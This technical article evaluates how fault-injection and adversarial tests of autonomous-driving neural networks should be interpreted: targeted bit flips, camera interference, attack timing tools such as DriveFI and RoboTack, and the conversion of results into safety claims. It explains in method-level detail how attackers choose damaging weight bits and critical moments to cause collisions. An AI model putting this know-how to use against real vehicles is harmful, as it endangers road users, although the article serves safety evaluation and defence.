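The file format also affected accuracy. The noise-trained classifier was 57% accurate under the most severe Gaussian noise when the images were kept in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published JPEG versions. A tester who saves disturbed camera frames as compressed files may therefore also be measuring the effect of compression.

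### Random and targeted bit flips

The effects of random and chosen changes differ just as much inside the network, where a tester can measure the size of a change by the number of flipped bits. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) attacked a version of the image classifier ResNet-18 that stores each weight in 8 bits. Their search uses gradients to pick a candidate bit in each layer, flips the candidate that increases the loss most, and repeats.

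The search reduced accuracy from 69.5% to below 0.2%, close to random guessing among 1,000 classes, by flipping 13 of 93.5 million bits (the median of five attempts). Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The paper's abstract gives the starting accuracy as 69.8%, the figure before conversion to 8 bits. For the larger ResNet-50, the text gives the share of flipped bits as 0.00003% in one place and 0.000003% in another. The correct share is about 0.000005%, or 11 of 204 million.

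The result depends heavily on how the network stores its weights. In an 8-bit weight, flipping the top bit changes the value by 128 steps, roughly the size of the largest weight in the layer. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, flipping the top bit of the exponent can turn 0.15625 into about 5 × 10³⁷. Rakin and colleagues found that one such flip in a randomly chosen weight was enough to make a floating-point ResNet-18 malfunction.

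Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured the effect of single flips in 19 floating-point image classifiers. In most of them, 40–50% of the parameters had at least one bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. For the classifier VGG16, they estimated how often one flip would do this much damage:

| What the attacker can choose | Success rate of one flip |
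|---|---|
| Neither the parameter nor the bit | At least 1.32% |
| The bit position, but not the parameter | 42.1% |
| Both, with knowledge of the model | 100% |

The 1.32% is 42.1% divided by the 32 bits in each parameter. It is a minimum because the calculation assumes that only the top exponent bit can do serious damage.

The difference in number format can explain why the two papers report such different effects from random flips. If each flip has a 1.32% chance of doing serious damage, 100 independent flips have a nearly three in four chance of doing so at least once, yet 100 flips barely affected the 8-bit ResNet-18. A tester who reports only "100 random bit flips" leaves out the number format, which may decide the result.

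Low-precision weights protect better against random faults than against attackers. When Hong and colleagues converted networks for handwritten digits to low precision, the share of parameters vulnerable to a single bit flip fell from about 50% to 1–2%. Rakin and colleagues still broke their 8-bit networks with a dozen or so flips that caused the damage in combination, so a test with one flip per run would make low precision look like a stronger defence than it is.

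Later work changed the assumptions about which bits an attacker can flip. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in a neighbouring row change. It can flip only some bits, and often in only one direction. In the data Hong and colleagues used, the number of bits that could change from 0 to 1 ranged from 1,365 to 21,538 across 12 memory chips. *DeepHammer* (2020) searches for damaging bits but skips any that the victim's memory cannot flip in the required direction. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) returns to full-precision networks and looks for the fewest flips that do the most damage.

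### Critical weights in two driving systems

Lower accuracy on photographs does not necessarily lead to a crash, so Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues injected weight faults into OpenPilot and Learning by Cheating and let both drive in CARLA (*Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*). In the earlier campaign, weight faults had no clear effect on Learning by Cheating, the 2019 agent.

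Each fault flipped two bits in one 32-bit weight and lasted for the whole run. An exhaustive test was impossible. Schmedding and colleagues put the number of possible double flips in Learning by Cheating at 21 billion, although this counts every pair of bits twice, and the correct number is about 10.5 billion. They ranked the weights by

importance = (g · w)²,

where w is the weight and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. This measure, a Taylor criterion, comes from work on removing unneeded weights from networks. It estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were set to zero.

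The researchers compared faults in randomly chosen weights with faults in the 500 and the 50 most important ones:

| System and outcome | No fault | Random weights | Top 500 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating, accidents | 0% | 5.9% | 12% | 14% |
| OpenPilot, hazards | 0% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| OpenPilot, accidents | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A hazard means the car followed another vehicle too closely or moved too far out of its lane. All these runs used the same curved road in cloudy weather, so the percentages do not describe driving in general. For instance, a fault in the part of Learning by Cheating that handles left turns matters only when the car turns left.

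Using the ranking made accidents in Learning by Cheating a little over twice as common, a small increase compared with the effect of targeted flips in image classifiers. This may be because the ranking selects the weight but not which bits to flip. Schmedding and colleagues do not explain how they chose the two bits. If they chose them at random, only 2 in 32 faults would include the top exponent bit. In a separate test, single flips in the exponent caused more hazards than double flips.

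The measure ranks weights by the effect of setting them to zero, which is a small change compared with multiplying them by an enormous number. A weight that hardly matters in normal driving would rank near the bottom, but it could still disrupt the network if a bit flip made it huge. The 14% is therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve by choosing both the weight and the bits.

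It is also not an estimate of how often random memory faults cause accidents, because a random fault has a chance of about one in 425,000 of hitting one of the top 50 weights in Learning by Cheating. The relevant figure for random faults is the 5.9%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points for this one drive.

OpenPilot had few accidents because it can hand control back to the driver. But its safety checks seem to have caught faults in important weights less often than random faults. Alerts that the planner could not find a workable path appeared in 19.8% of runs with random faults, 10.9% with faults in the top 500 weights and 4.0% with faults in the top 50. A likely explanation is that random faults often produce impossible outputs, which are easy to detect, while faults in important weights more often produce a plausible but wrong path. The size of this difference is uncertain,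 because the alerts listed for the top 50 add up to 8.3% of runs, but the paper reports driver interventions in 18.3%.

A fault's location also affects whether a protection works. Schmedding and colleagues added Ranger, which limits the values passed between layers to the range seen in fault-free driving. For one fault in layer 10 and another in layer 30 of Learning by Cheating, Ranger cut accidents from 100% of runs to none. For a fault in layer 37, close to the output, the car still crashed every time, because a value limited to the edge of the normal range can still be very wrong for the current scene.

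### Structured faults and coarse control

Real camera faults rarely change each pixel independently. Suppose a fault brightens every pixel by ε. In the linear model, this is the change an attacker would choose if all the weights are positive, but it leaves the score unchanged if the weights sum to zero. A natural fault can therefore be as harmful as an optimised attack or harmless, depending on how its pattern lines up with the network's weights.

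Patterned noise has a similar effect. If the noise is the same throughout each block of 8 × 8 pixels and three colours, 192 values change together. If the weights within each block also have the same sign, this noise moves the score about 14 times (√192) as far as independent noise of the same size. Blur, dirt on the lens and lost image rows all affect neighbouring pixels together, so independent pixel noise is a poor substitute for them.

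Some deliberate attacks also leave much of the pattern outside the attacker's control. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied electromagnetic signals that interfere with a camera's circuits. The camera transmits the image row by row, and the interference makes it lose some rows. The software then reads the colours in the following rows incorrectly, which leaves coloured strips across the picture. The attacker can produce more strips by using more power, but cannot set individual pixels.

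Liao and colleagues simulated 1–6 strips as a mild attack, 7–12 as moderate and 13–20 as severe. They applied them to recorded driving scenes and tested three perception networks. The table gives the average loss, relative to the score without an attack:

| Task and scene | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting vehicles, motorway | 21.7% | 52.7% | 70.9% |
| Detecting vehicles, city street | 10.3% | 35.8% | 59.3% |
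| Finding the drivable area, motorway | 2.7% | 7.7% | 13.7% |
| Finding the drivable area, city street | 2.3% | 7.2% | 12.5% |

The same strips harmed vehicle detection far more than drivable-area detection. Nobody used these outputs to drive a car, so the losses are not collision rates.

Liao and colleagues checked their simulation against photographs taken during real interference and found no significant difference in the loss of detection accuracy. However, they copied the number and position of the strips from those photographs, so the comparison supports the way they draw a strip but does not test whether the simulation places strips realistically on its own.

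An attack with coarse control can still be strong, because the disturbance can be large. If interference changes the values in ten full rows of the 384 × 160 image by 0.2 each, the change has a Euclidean length of about 21, compared with 13.5 for an optimised change of 8/255 at every pixel.

Random faults and fully optimised attacks are therefore the two ends of a range:

| Disturbance | What the attacker chooses | What is left to chance |
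|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise or a random memory fault | Nothing | Everything |
| Electromagnetic interference | Strength of the signal | Most of the pattern in the image |
| Rowhammer with knowledge of the network | Which of the available bits to flip | Which bits the memory chip can flip |
| Digital attack on the camera image | Every pixel, within the budget | Very little |

A test can represent any point in this range by searching over the settings the attacker controls and drawing the rest at random:

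failure rate under attack = max over c of E[failure | c].

Here c stands for the attacker's choices, and E is the average over everything left to chance. The formula gives the average failure rate for random faults when the attacker controls nothing, and the worst case when the attacker controls everything.

Suppose coloured strips cause a collision in 5% of runs when they are mild, 20% when moderate and 15% when severe, perhaps because severe interference often makes the car stop. If a faulty cable produces these levels in 80%, 15% and 5% of cases, the average collision rate is

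0.80 × 5% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 15% = 7.75%.

An attacker who controls only the strength would choose the moderate level and cause a collision in 20% of runs. Suppose that all the collisions at this level come from 40% of the scenes, and that in each of those scenes half of the possible strip positions cause a collision. An attacker who could also choose the positions would raise the rate to 40% without adding any strips.

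## Random timing and chosen timing in simulated driving

An attacker with little control over how a disturbance looks may still control when it begins and how long it lasts. The same disturbance can cause a crash at one moment and be harmless at another, so test results can differ greatly depending on whether disturbances start at random or chosen times.

### One critical moment in a thousand

Suppose a tester injects one brief fault per run at a random moment. In 0.1% of moments, such as when a pedestrian steps out close ahead, the fault causes a collision 60% of the time. At any other moment the chance is 0.01%. The average collision rate is

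0.001 × 0.60 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%.

At an average collision rate of 0.07% per random trial, the chance of seeing no collision in 1,000 trials is (1 − 0.0007)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 50%. An attacker who can choose the moment causes a collision 60% of the time, roughly 860 times the average rate.

A tester who sees no collisions in 1,000 randomly timed trials can conclude that the average collision rate is probably below 0.3%, but that bound does not apply to an attacker who chooses the timing.

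The 60% figure applies only if the attacker always recognises a critical moment. Suppose instead that the attacker has one attempt and relies on a signal that appears in 90% of critical moments and 1% of ordinary ones. Because ordinary moments are much more common, only about 8% of the signals occur in critical moments, and the attack causes a collision about 5% of the time. A test of chosen timing should therefore state what the attacker can observe.

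The chance that a randomly timed disturbance causes danger also depends on how long it lasts. If the critical moment is one second of a 1,000-second drive, and a disturbance is dangerous whenever it overlaps that second, a very brief disturbance started at random overlaps it about 0.1% of the time. A ten-second disturbance does so about 1.1% of the time, and one that lasts for the whole drive always does. Nascimento and colleagues distinguish transient faults, which are temporary, from intermittent faults, which recur at irregular intervals, and permanent faults, which last until someone repairs or replaces the component. The choice of moment matters most for transient faults.

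### DriveFI and the safety potential

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a tool called DriveFI to find moments when a single accidental fault is dangerous. It ranks moments by the car's safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop.

d_stop is the distance the car needs to stop when braking as hard as is comfortable, and d_safe is the distance it can travel without hitting anything. The car counts as safe while δ is positive both along its path and sideways.

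A car travelling at 33.5 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 140 metres to stop. If the margin δ is 20 metres, the speed has to rise by about 2.3 m/s to use it up. If δ is 2 metres, a rise of 0.24 m/s is enough. In one of the paper's examples, another car changes lanes and cuts δ from 20 metres to 2, and a throttle fault at that moment leads to a crash.

The value of δ depends on how the tester measures d_safe. Jha and colleagues also describe d_safe as the distance to the closest object in the car's path. By that definition, a car following another at motorway speed would almost always count as unsafe, even if both cars had the same speed. The search includes only moments that are safe before the fault, so it would skip most motorway driving.

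DriveFI predicts the effect of a fault with a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables feeding into it. The graph follows the structure of the driving software, from perceived objects to planned commands, smoothed commands and the car's motion, and links each time step to the next. The researchers trained the network on runs with and without random faults.

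The search goes through a golden run one camera frame at a time. For each possible fault, it sets the affected variable to the faulty value, keeps the golden values of everything the fault cannot influence, and predicts the car's speed and direction at the next step. If δ was positive before the fault and the predicted δ is zero or negative, DriveFI marks the fault as critical. The researchers then simulated the marked faults.

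DriveFI searched for critical faults in Apollo 3.0 in three urban scenarios. With 41 fault types and 2,400 frames per scenario, there were 295,200 possible faults. DriveFI marked 561 as critical in less than four hours, and 460 of those (82%) caused a hazard in simulation. A hazard meant the car came within a metre of an obstacle in its path or moved more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

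The four hours exclude the 54 hours spent simulating the marked faults and the time spent on the runs that supplied the training data. The paper's claimed 3,690-fold acceleration is the ratio of 615 days of simulation to the four-hour search, but 615 days would cover only one scenario. Simulating every fault in all three scenarios would take about five years at the same speed. Searching and simulating the marked faults took 58 hours, which is about 760 times faster, not counting the training runs.

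Nobody ran the exhaustive test, so it is unclear how many critical faults DriveFI missed. The critical faults occurred in just 68 of the 7,200 frames, so the 460 confirmed faults do not represent 460 separate weaknesses. These frames were mainly from moments when the software first registered a pedestrian, when the car began to brake, and when it turned with no car ahead to follow. One scenario had no critical frames because no other vehicle was in the car's lane.

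### What the random injections missed

By comparison, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. Timing alone does not explain this difference, because 5,000 faults drawn at random from the list that DriveFI searched should have caused about eight hazards (5,000 × 460/295,200), with about a 1 in 2,400 chance of causing none.

The random campaign included faults very different from those in DriveFI's search. In 2,400 of the random experiments, the researchers flipped bits in the graphics processor running DriveAV, Nvidia's driving system, and only 1.9% of those flips changed a driving command. DriveFI's search used a different driving system and directly replaced software outputs with extreme values.

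Longer-lasting faults caused hazards even without a search for the right moment. The researchers corrupted the throttle command in both systems for 30 consecutive frames, about four seconds. In one run, DriveAV recovered by braking. In another, the fault hit Apollo when the car no longer had enough time to stop. The finding that random injection caused no hazards therefore applies only to single faults, which the next sensor reading or the smoothing of commands can correct.

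### RoboTack and two kinds of random attack

Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, applied the safety potential, δ, to deliberate attacks. Their attack, RoboTack, alters camera images so that the car misjudges where another road user is going. A pedestrian may seem to disappear, or a parked car may seem to pull out. A small neural network predicts how low δ will fall if the attack starts now and lasts for a given number of frames, and RoboTack starts the attack only if that value is low enough.

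In simulations with Apollo 5.0, RoboTack forced emergency braking in 640 of 851 runs (75.2%), while random attacks did so in 3 of 131 (2.3%). RoboTack caused accidents in 299 of 568 runs (52.6%), and the random attacks caused none. The 568 runs exclude scenarios with nothing actually in the car's path.

An "accident" here is a run in which δ fell below four metres, because the simulator stopped running at shorter distances. Some cars in these runs might still have been able to stop without contact.

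The paper reports 33 times more emergency braking with chosen timing than with random timing. But the random group had only three events, so the exact 95% interval for its rate is wide, from 0.5% to 6.5%. Even if the chosen-timing rate were known to be exactly 75.2%, the ratio could be from about 11 to 160. A common approximation for the ratio of two rates gives a range of 11 to 101.

A larger problem is that the random attacks were tested in a different scenario, where the car followed another vehicle among random traffic. The targeted road user and the type of deception were also chosen at random. RoboTack was tested in scenarios built around a specific conflict, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. The factor of 33 therefore combines the effects of scenario, target, deception and timing.

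A more restricted comparison in the same paper comes closer to isolating timing. It used RoboTack's scenarios and its method of choosing the target and deception, but started the attack at random and continued it for a random 15 to 85 frames:

| Scenario and deception | Braking, chosen timing | Braking, random timing | Accidents, chosen timing | Accidents, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead seems to disappear | 53.5% | 11.6% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
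| Car ahead seems to leave the lane | 37.3% | 7.3% | 17.3% | 2.8% |
| Crossing pedestrian seems to disappear | 94.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% | 10.4% |
| Crossing pedestrian seems to leave the lane | 97.8% | 6.6% | 84.1% | 3.5% |
| Parked car seems to enter the lane | 94.6% | 50.0% | – | – |
| Pedestrian beside the lane seems to enter it | 78.5% | 48.1% | – | – |
| All runs | 75.2% | 27.0% | 52.6% | 5.1% |

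Random timing forced emergency braking in 230 of 851 runs and caused 29 accidents in 568 runs. Chosen timing forced emergency braking 2.8 times as often (95% interval 2.5 to 3.1) and caused accidents about ten times as often (7 to 15). The effect on accidents is much better established than the factor of 33, but the comparison changes start time and duration together, so it can't separate their effects.

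Emergency braking in this table can also be either the right response or the harm itself, so a combined total is hard to interpret. Braking hard is right when a hidden pedestrian reappears, because the attack has created a danger, but it is the harm when a parked car only seems to pull out.

The overall accident rate also depends on the mix of scenarios. Jha and colleagues report success in 84.1% of runs with pedestrians and 31.7% of runs with vehicles, but each figure comes from only one row of the table. Combining both rows for each type of road user gives accident rates of 83.3% for pedestrians and 22.4% for vehicles.

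### When the right start is not enough

*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) used rules instead of a trained predictor to choose when to attack. For example, faulty acceleration begins when the car is close to the vehicle ahead and closing in. The paper calls this a context-aware attack and tests it on OpenPilot in CARLA. The attack changed the control commands directly, so the results do not show whether an attacker could have produced the same commands by causing perception errors.

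All the scenarios involved approaching a slower vehicle. A hazard meant following too closely, leaving the lane, or stopping with no vehicle ahead. Golden runs had no hazards or accidents:

| Start | Duration | Command values | Hazards | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5–2.5 s | Fixed | 39.8% | 22.9% |
| Random | 2.5 s | Fixed | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| Context-aware | Random, 0.5–2.5 s | Fixed | 26.9% | 23.1% |
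| Context-aware | Context-aware | Fixed | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| Context-aware | Context-aware | Adapted to avoid detection | 83.4% | 44.5% |

The first row summarises 14,400 runs and each of the others 1,440. About 40% of the randomly timed OpenPilot runs led to hazards, but none of DriveFI's random single-fault runs did. The OpenPilot attacks sent extreme commands for up to 2.5 seconds, always in a scenario with a slower car ahead. "Random" describes how the tester chose the moment, but the results also depend on the settings the tester fixed in advance.

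With a random duration, the context-aware start caused fewer hazards than a random start. An attacker who can choose the start could always choose it at random, so the best way of choosing cannot do worse than random. The context-aware rules must therefore have started short attacks at poor moments, possibly because they start an attack as soon as the car enters a dangerous situation, when it still has time to recover, whereas some random attacks start later.

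Zhou and colleagues also plotted start time against duration for the acceleration attacks. Attacks that began before 24 or 25 seconds caused no hazard, however long they lasted. Later attacks had to last at least 1.5 seconds to cause one. With starts drawn evenly from 5 to 40 seconds and durations from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, about 44% of attacks would begin late enough and half would last long enough, so about 22% would meet both conditions. Choosing a late enough start would raise this to 50%. The combined results for all six attack types showed the opposite effect, so this pattern cannot hold for all of them.

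Choosing the duration as well raised the hazard rate from 26.9% to 76.6%, but that may be only because the attacks lasted longer. The paper doesn't report their durations. Acceleration attacks with fixed command values took an average of 3.3 seconds to cause a hazard, so many probably exceeded the 2.5-second maximum of the other strategies. A fair test of timing would give every strategy the same maximum duration.

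The final change, adapting the command values, increased hazards but reduced accidents. Hazards from braking attacks rose from 41.2% to 96.2%, although none of them ended in a collision. Accidents from left-steering attacks fell from 72.9% to 0.4%, probably because the adapted steering changes were smaller. Whether the adapted attack seems stronger therefore depends on whether testers count hazards or accidents.

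The adapted values also stayed within the limits beyond which the simulated driver would notice an unusual command, so the driver hardly ever intervened, even when the car accelerated towards the vehicle ahead. A real driver might react to the shrinking gap.

### Bit flips and the driving context

A memory fault can also be harmless in one driving situation and dangerous in another. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped two bits in the weights of OpenPilot's neural network. They varied both the choice of bits and the moment of the flip, using context rules similar to those in the 2022 study. Their bit search began with the 100 weights that mattered most to the predicted path, then looked for flips that caused a specific error, such as unwanted acceleration. The table compares this search with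 random bits and with random choices among the 20 most important weights:

| Timing | Bits | Too close to car ahead | Out of lane | Forward collisions | Side collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden runs | None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | From top 20 weights | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | Searched | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Context | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
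| Context | From top 20 weights | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Context | Searched | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Most of the difference came from the choice of bits. With searched bits, context timing raised forward collisions by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error of about 6 points for 400 runs per condition. Side collisions rose even less. Unsafe following and lane departures rose more clearly, by about 11 and 8 points.

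Two features of the experiment help explain why timing had a small effect on collisions. The "random" flips all occurred between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was already fast and close to the vehicle ahead. The flipped bits also stayed in memory, so a fault that came too early could still take effect when the dangerous moment arrived. Context timing shortened the average time between flip and hazard from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds, which fits this explanation.

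Zhao and colleagues report that their method finds 29.56 times as many hazard-causing faults as the strongest baseline. That figure matches the ratio of the summed hazard rates, (42.25 + 76)/(3 + 1), so it is not a comparison of how many distinct faults each method found, and it counts a run with both kinds of hazard twice. The same calculation still gives 24.75 when the search chooses the bits but the timing is random. The baselines flipped only sign bits, while the search could choose exponent bits, which are more damaging.

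On OpenPilot 0.10.3, a newer version, flipping bits found by search at moments chosen from the driving context caused forward collisions in 27.5% of runs across two scenarios. The researchers did not repeat the random-timing test on this version, so the result confirms that the network is vulnerable to flips in chosen bits but does not show the effect of timing.

### A limited number of attempts

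Timing matters more when the attacker can interfere only a few times. In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) trained an attacker to decide at each time step whether to act and whether to delay the camera image or the car's numerical data, such as its speed. Each delay used up part of a fixed budget. The attacker could see its remaining budget and the commands the driving system would have given without interference.

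In CARLA, this attacker caused collisions at more than twice the rate of the strongest competing attack against one type of driving policy, with 17.8% fewer attempts. It therefore caused at least 2.4 times as many collisions per attempt. The attacker learned when to act by trial and error, so the result also depends on how well the training worked.

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) proposes a simpler way to spend a limited budget on a policy that learned by imitation. It measures the entropy of the policy's choice of action:

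H = −Σ π(a) · log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of choosing action a. Low entropy means that the policy strongly prefers a few actions, which suggests that few actions are appropriate and that a wrong one would do more harm. In driving, this signal could mislead the attacker. A policy on a straight, empty road may also be almost certain to keep going straight, although a brief steering error there would do little harm. A tester should therefore check whether low entropy coincides with a small safety potential before using it to choose moments.

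### Sampling, searching and attacking

Nascimento and colleagues note that fault injection serves both fault removal and fault forecasting. For forecasting, such as estimating coverage, the tester samples faults and moments at their natural rates, so rare critical moments are also rare in the sample.

A tester who wants to remove weaknesses can search for the most damaging accidental faults, as DriveFI does. A confirmed fault shows that a crash is possible and suggests where to add protection, but it doesn't show how often the crash would occur. Zhao and colleagues put the number of possible double bit flips in their driving system at more than 53 billion, so a cosmic ray is extremely unlikely to hit a particular pair, even if flipping that pair nearly always causes a crash.

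Even a tester who knows the critical moments cannot forecast the average collision rate precisely. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the tester knows which 0.1% of moments are critical and runs 500 trials there and 500 elsewhere. The critical moments contribute about 0.06 percentage points to the average collision rate. If the other 500 trials produce no collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate at ordinary moments is still about 0.6%, ten times that contribution, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the moments that seemed safe.

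An attacker also chooses what to disturb and when, but only among disturbances they can cause and moments they can recognise. A fault that DriveFI found therefore does not by itself prove that an attack is possible. An attacker who can alter only the camera image may be unable to set the throttle to its maximum in a particular frame. An attacker who can write to the throttle command, however, would have little reason to stop after a single frame, so DriveFI's single-fault limit would understate the danger.

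The same simulated crash can lead to different conclusions about memory errors and attacks. If a double bit flip as the car closes in on another vehicle causes a collision, an engineer studying memory errors needs to know how often such flips occur at such moments, while one studying attacks needs to know whether anyone could flip those two bits in that car's memory in time.

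## Turning the results into a safety claim

To turn a crash count into a safety claim, a tester has to add how often random faults occur on the road or what an attacker can do, neither of which the simulation can supply. With a fault rate, the tester can express the claim as a rate, such as failures per hour. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often attacks will occur, so the tester has to express a claim about attacks as limits, such as the largest patch that the car withstood.

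| Result | What a tester can claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Faults drawn at their natural frequencies cause failures in 2 of 1,000 runs | A failure rate, once the tester knows how often the faults occur | The effect of attacks, and of faults left out of the test |
| A guided search finds a dangerous accidental fault | The car has this weakness | How often the fault occurs |
| An attack search finds collisions in 20 of 100 scenes | An attacker with the stated limits can cause collisions in at least these 20 scenes | Whether a better search would find more, and whether anyone will try |
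| An attack search finds no collisions | This search found none within the stated limits | Whether another search would |

### A failure rate for random faults

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. It grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could avoid it. For grade D, the strictest, the target is fewer than one violation of a safety goal per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). A safety goal is a top-level requirement, such as "the car must not leave its lane unintentionally".

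Suppose the memory that stores a network's weights suffers one random bit flip per million hours. A tester draws 3,000 flips at random from all the stored bits and from all moments of typical driving, and the car violates the safety goal in six runs. Multiplying the fault rate by the share of faults that the car does not handle safely (one minus the coverage) gives

10⁻⁶ × 6/3,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁹ violations per hour.

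With six failures in 3,000 runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of runs that fail is about 0.39%, so the failure rate is probably below 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The memory meets the target but may use 39% of it, and the target also has to cover the processor, the sensors and the other hardware behind this safety goal. Even if the memory could use the whole target, the upper bound on its failure rate would exceed the target above about 2.5 bit flips per million hours. Anyone with field data on this type of memory can check whether the real bit-flip rate is higher than that.

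The tester has to count violations of the safety goal, not collisions. The hazard's grade already takes into account how often other traffic is nearby, so counting collisions would credit the car twice for empty roads. If only one of the six lane departures led to a collision, for example, the result would look six times better than it does when every departure is counted.

### Why a fixed attack probability fails

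Treating attacks the same way, by multiplying their frequency by their success rate, can underestimate collisions because attackers may change methods in response to a defence. Suppose a fleet suffers 100 attacks a year, 90 with patches and 10 through the camera feed, and half of each kind cause a collision, for a total of 50 collisions. If the developer adds a filter that stops every patch, the calculation predicts five collisions a year, assuming attack frequencies stay fixed. But if all the patch attackers switch to the camera feed and succeed as often as before, there will still be 50. Some of them would probably lack the skill or access to switch, so the true number may be somewhere in between, but no test of the car can determine it.

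In *Model-Based Evaluation* (2004), Nicol, Sanders and Trivedi surveyed methods for calculating reliability to see which also work for security. They found that many do, but that human intent causes a basic difficulty. Security failures depend on one another and on the state of the system, and attackers learn over time. The usual probability models represent these failures poorly, even though they may look random to an outside observer.

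They still see a use for assumed attack probabilities in sensitivity analysis, which examines how a conclusion changes with its assumptions. Suppose a manufacturer tolerates one attack-related collision per 10 million hours, and 20% of attempted attacks cause one. It can then tolerate at most one attempt per two million hours. That rate is a target for other security measures, such as protecting the camera link, rather than a prediction of how many attempts there will be. Nicol and colleagues likewise expect most security models to be more useful for design decisions than for precise statements about how secure one system is.

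### A worst case within stated limits

A tester can avoid having to estimate how often attacks happen by looking for the worst outcome an attacker with stated limits could cause. If the attacker has only a few options, the tester can try them all. For example, electromagnetic interference with four strengths and five durations has 20 combinations.

The highest of 20 measured collision rates tends to be too high, because chance helps decide which combination ranks highest. If every combination had a true collision rate of 10% and the tester ran each one 100 times, the highest measured rate would typically be about 16%. Running the apparent worst combination again in new scenes corrects this. When no run fails, the tester can make the opposite mistake and understate the risk. With n runs of each combination, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 3/n for a single combination, but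 a bound that holds for all 20 at once is about 6/n.

An attacker who controls every pixel has far too many options for a tester to try them all, so the tester has to search for ones that cause collisions. If the search finds none, the tester has to report the search effort, including the convergence checks, with the safety claim.

An engineer used to failure rates might object that a worst-case result at an arbitrary ε is weak evidence about risk on the road. Researchers did not choose ε = 8/255 by studying what attackers do, and a car that fails at that value might drive for decades without anyone attempting such an attack.

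A collision rate estimated from past driving is of little use for predicting the risk from a new attacker. Suppose a fleet completes 10 million trips without an attack-related collision. If nothing changes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such collisions is about three in 10 million trips. If someone publishes a working adversarial patch next month, that bound no longer applies, because the earlier trips contain no information about how the cars react to the patch.

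Each argument identifies a real weakness. The objection is strongest when the limit ε has no physical meaning. A limit such as "a printed patch of up to 0.25 m² on a parked car" is much easier to relate to the road, and readers who disagree with it can use a response curve to apply a different one. Even with such a limit, the worst case doesn't measure risk, so a manufacturer can't use it alone to decide whether spending on patch detection or on better brakes would prevent more deaths.

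### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers ask how long a system runs before it fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed asking how much effort an attacker has to spend before a security breach. Time is a poor measure for this, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, and an attacker can practise on a different copy of the system. They define the security function

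R(e) = P(E > e),

where E is the effort needed for the next breach. R(e) is the probability that the system withstands an attack on which the attacker spends effort e.

In the simplest model, each additional hour of effort has the same chance of success, so the probability that the system withstands effort e is R(e) = exp(−λe). If λ is 0.01 per hour, the system has a 37% chance of withstanding 100 hours of effort, whether one attacker spends 100 hours or 100 attackers spend one hour each. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that real attacks work like this. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which makes later hours less productive, but they also learn from failure, which has the opposite effect. For example, if 1,000 passwords are equally likely, the first guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but after 900 different wrong guesses the next has a 1% chance.

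DERAIL's iteration sweep provides a small effort curve for a driving planner. Going from 5 to 10 iterations produced collisions in 10 of the 54 scenes that had none at 5. Going from 25 to 50 produced them in 7 of the 38 scenes that had none at 25. The share was about 18% both times, but the second increase took five times as many added iterations, as we would expect if the search finds collisions in the easiest scenes first. These shares assume that a scene with a collision after a short search also has one after a longer search.

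Littlewood and colleagues also ask whether R(e) ever reaches zero, or whether some systems would withstand even unlimited effort. In a driving test, scenes with nobody to hit would keep R(e) above zero.

Iterations measure only part of an attacker's effort. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* also includes the attacker's education, skill and experience, as well as computing time, time online and working hours. Littlewood and colleagues suggested measuring effort by letting cooperative attackers try to break into a chosen system. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) reported two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward. An autonomous driving developer could similarly record the hours, computing time and failed attempts of the team that builds an attack.

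Estimating the expected number of breaches per year from an effort figure also requires knowing how much effort attackers will spend each year. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately left this out because the information is hard to obtain.

### Rating how feasible an attack is

ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, replaces a numerical attack probability with a feasibility rating from high to very low. One of its methods uses five factors, applied here to two attacks on a driving camera:

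| Factor | Patch prepared in advance | Image altered during the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Long for the first patch, short for copies | Time to develop the attack and to break into the car |
| Expertise | Machine learning | Machine learning and vehicle electronics |
| Knowledge of the system | The network, or a similar one to practise on | The network and the camera connection |
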